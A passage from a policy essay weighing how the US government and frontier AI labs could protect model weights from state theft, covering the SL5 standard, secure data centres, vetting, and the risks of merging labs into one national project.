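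Writing a binding standard would also take technical work. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. NIST, the US standards agency, has begun to look at the gaps, and its July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, offers basic recommendations.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, and publish both within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories. These examiners could notice a missed deadline sooner than an inspector who visited once a year.

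The government could start sharing intelligence sooner. Harris and Harris recommend that it regularly brief the labs on threats and quickly declassify information that would help them. They also want the NSA to work directly with every frontier lab on software security. None of this requires the labs to share secrets with one another.

Labs can share the cost of research too. Brundage suggests that governments and philanthropists pay for open-source software that lets a lab's employees use and adapt a model without being able to copy its weights. This would save only part of the cost because labs' systems differ and each would still need some custom work. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, also calls for joint security research, arguing that no company can defend alone against weaknesses that span several companies.

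### The SL5 standard

The most detailed plan for protecting separate labs against leading states is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from the task force that Thiergart co-leads. The goal is for frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The first draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Competing labs can evidently cooperate on security design, since senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though it does not claim their endorsement.

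Under the draft, a lab would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each within a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent anyone from copying the weights out over the network, even if other defences failed. Only tested and digitally signed code could run in an enclave, and staff would have to carry large amounts of data out on encrypted storage devices. Two people with the highest clearance would have to be present whenever anyone was in a secure area.

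The rules allow some ordinary research. Staff could work from a secure office in a city such as San Francisco, and AI systems could run experiments in confined parts of the network outside the enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues expect the main users to be labs close to fully automating AI research. They argue that a model's value would then come more from the lab's own research than from sales to customers.

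They also list problems they have not solved. Private background checks may be too weak to stop a leading state's spies, so labs may need classified contracts or new laws. Nobody can reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has tampered with. Commercial AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and new chip features take years to develop.

Training one model across several sites might also become impossible. The team is unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Without those connections, couriers would have to carry updates between sites, perhaps once a day. This would especially hinder a merged project that wanted to pool chips from many data centres.

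### A national sprint

Under Nevo's proposal, the government would do much of the preparation. The White House would coordinate several agencies over two to three years, aiming to make SL5 available to labs that need it rather than impose it immediately. The NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA would give labs better ways to audit their software. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop methods for rewriting insecure code and proving that the new version works as intended. Other agencies would improve staff screening, test hardware and trace the origins of components.

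Nevo also wants the NSA, CIA and US Cyber Command to test the labs every three months by attacking them, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and stolen staff credentials. Ordinary security firms cannot reproduce everything a leading state can do, so a lab that passed only a commercial test might still be vulnerable.

New buildings would be the largest expense. The Defense or Energy Department would first fund small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. If the pilots worked, the government would build full-scale SL5 facilities for tens of billions of dollars. It would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as they do the Energy Department's national laboratories.

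The cost is large for a security programme but less so for the AI industry. Harris and Harris cite expected infrastructure spending of $300 billion by the big cloud companies in 2025, six times the cost of even a $50 billion programme. A delay of a year or two may be harder for labs to accept, which is why Nevo wants to develop the tools before anyone needs them.

### Secure data centres for finished models

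RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that would protect trained models at SL5. The design divides the system into parts connected by data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most sensitive components work as intended.

RAND says the necessary technology already exists but recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so a finished data centre is probably still some way off. It would have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND recommends such data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

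*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) proposes similar design choices for a data centre that could withstand a state attacker. It would tolerate delays, operate intermittently, have no networking and keep few people on site. Comer and Young doubt that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre can protect it as well. A research lab that changes its code every day could not easily work under these conditions, but an agency running a finished model might be able to.

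Several labs could use one such building without sharing their models. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can prove to a distant owner which software they are running. A lab could check this proof before sending encrypted weights that only the chip could decrypt. The building's operator and the other labs would never see the weights. For now, this would work better for running models than for training them.

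Sharing a building is a partial consolidation, since it combines guards and machines but not research. Another form of partial consolidation builds on a suggestion in Hadshar and Davidson's note for Forethought that private companies could adapt and sell a central project's models. The project would do only the initial training and safety testing. This would bring the most expensive weights together but leave some research and customer service with the companies. The weights would stay in one place only if the companies adapted the models remotely, without taking copies.

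### Could Washington secure several labs?

Hadshar and Davidson think the US government could provide strong security for several projects or require them to have it. The government would have a reason to act because it wants to keep model weights from China, and companies with enormous profits at stake might pay to meet even very strict rules. Research breakthroughs could also make protection cheaper. But they acknowledge that good enough security might be possible for one project and not for several. They see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect more than one, though they add that they are not experts.

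The strongest practical objection is that experts are scarce. If four labs each went through one of Nevo's exercises every three months, the government would have to run 16 a year, compared with four for a merged project. A team that needed six weeks for each exercise could run about eight a year, enough for only two labs. The government could train more teams, but that might take longer than writing the rules.

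Slow enforcement would leave the weakest lab exposed. Suppose three labs have equally good models, and meeting a standard cuts each lab's annual risk of theft from 20% to 2%. If all three comply, a thief has a 6% chance of getting a model that year. If one misses the deadline, the chance is 23%. A rule that barred a lab from training more capable models until it complied would pressure the slowest lab, but would not protect the model it already had.

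The government could save effort by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models. Thiergart and colleagues limit SL5 to "covered models" above a threshold that each lab sets. Binding rules would need a common threshold, because otherwise a lab could avoid them by setting its own threshold too high.

Algorithmic insights are harder to protect this way. A lab with a mediocre model may know valuable methods, including some that new employees brought from a rival. Brundage therefore thinks that protecting weights is a more realistic goal than keeping most algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the strongest protection for insights requires government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel. A government could impose those rules on several labs, but a researcher who disliked them could move to a lab that enforced them less strictly.

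Harris and Harris are preparing for a national project, but they don't want the government to run it day to day. Most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that the state could manage such fast-moving research. Harris and Harris recommend a public-private partnership in which the government supervises at a high level and closely monitors security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Private investors would keep paying for better models in return for some of the profits, while the government would pay for security and oversight. If one department had to oversee the project, the officials they interviewed favoured the Energy Department because of its experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation.

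Much of this arrangement would also work with several labs. The government could pay directly for the protection that investors won't fund and place its own monitors in each company. Harris and Harris say the existing labs need excellent security even if a national project never goes ahead.

### Can shared defences fail together?

Labs that share a data centre also share its weaknesses. Suppose three labs each have their own site, with an independent 10% chance of theft at each. A thief gets at least one model 27% of the time and all three 0.1% of the time. If the labs move to a better-guarded shared site, they might face a 6% chance of a breach of the common defences that exposes all three models, and each lab might have a further 2% chance of a theft through its own mistakes. The chance of at least one theft would then fall to 12%, but the chance of losing all three models would rise to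 6%.

Identical standards can expose every lab to the same flaws if they lead the labs to buy the same products. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each connection between sites. If each device has an independent 10% chance of containing a usable flaw, there is a 1% chance that both do. If three labs all use the same two devices, there is therefore a 1% chance that all three are exposed at once. If each lab uses a different pair, there is about a 3% chance that at least one is exposed, but almost no chance that all are. A standard could preserve some of this variety by specifying how well a defence must work and letting labs choose among approved products.

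A shared building would also be an attractive target for sabotage. Harris and Harris point out that disabling a secure data centre may force its owner to move urgent work to a less secure one, where theft is easier. If several labs depended on the same building, they would all have to move at once. Keeping a second secure site ready would reduce this danger but add to the cost.

### The risks of moving to one project

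A merged project might be safer once it was running, but the process of merging could expose the labs to attack. They would need to link their networks, copy weights and research data to new systems, and erase the old copies. During the move, attackers could look for a forgotten server or an account that should have been disabled. Staff who did not yet know one another would also find it harder to recognise an impostor.

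Secure buildings might not be ready in time. Several teams told Harris and Harris that, according to their preliminary findings, nobody could upgrade an existing data centre to the security level a national project would need. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that some security features are possible only if builders include them from the start. A government in a hurry would have to choose between waiting for new buildings and concentrating its most valuable work in existing ones.

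Vetting would create another gap, because the project would depend on many researchers from abroad and ordinary clearances are slow. Harris and Harris want a faster process that uses more sources, and an executive order that would let labs dismiss people based on the checks. Until investigators finished, the project would have to keep unvetted staff working or do without them.

Dismissed researchers would take their knowledge with them. Suppose a merger brings together 600 researchers and 10% fail the checks. If each of those 60 people has an independent 1% chance of passing secrets to a foreign government, there is a 45% chance that at least one will. Some would be loyal people whom the checks had wrongly rejected, and losing their jobs might make them less loyal. According to the insider-threat guidance in the SL5 draft, some insider crimes follow a period of discontent and conflict at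 work.

Others might leave by choice because they did not want to relocate, live under surveillance or work for the government. Harris and Harris expect many of the best researchers to accept the inconvenience because they see their work as a calling. The project could also offer less sensitive jobs to people who failed the checks, or pay them not to join a competitor for a time. Either measure might reduce their resentment, though they would still have their knowledge.

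Separate labs would still face some of the same trouble from strict vetting and some of the same risks from moving models into a shared data centre. But a merger would also combine management and cut duplicated jobs, perhaps while the labs were moving their systems. Separate labs could make the changes one lab at a time and learn from the first lab's mistakes.

A merger that temporarily raises the risk of theft could take years to make up for it. Suppose a thief currently has a 20% chance each year of getting a frontier model, and a merger raises this to 35% for two years and then lowers it to 5%. Counting from the start of the merger, the total chance of a theft would be lower than without one only after about four and a half years. If the separate labs could instead cut their combined annual risk to 10% after the same two years, the merger would take almost ten years to lower the total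 risk.
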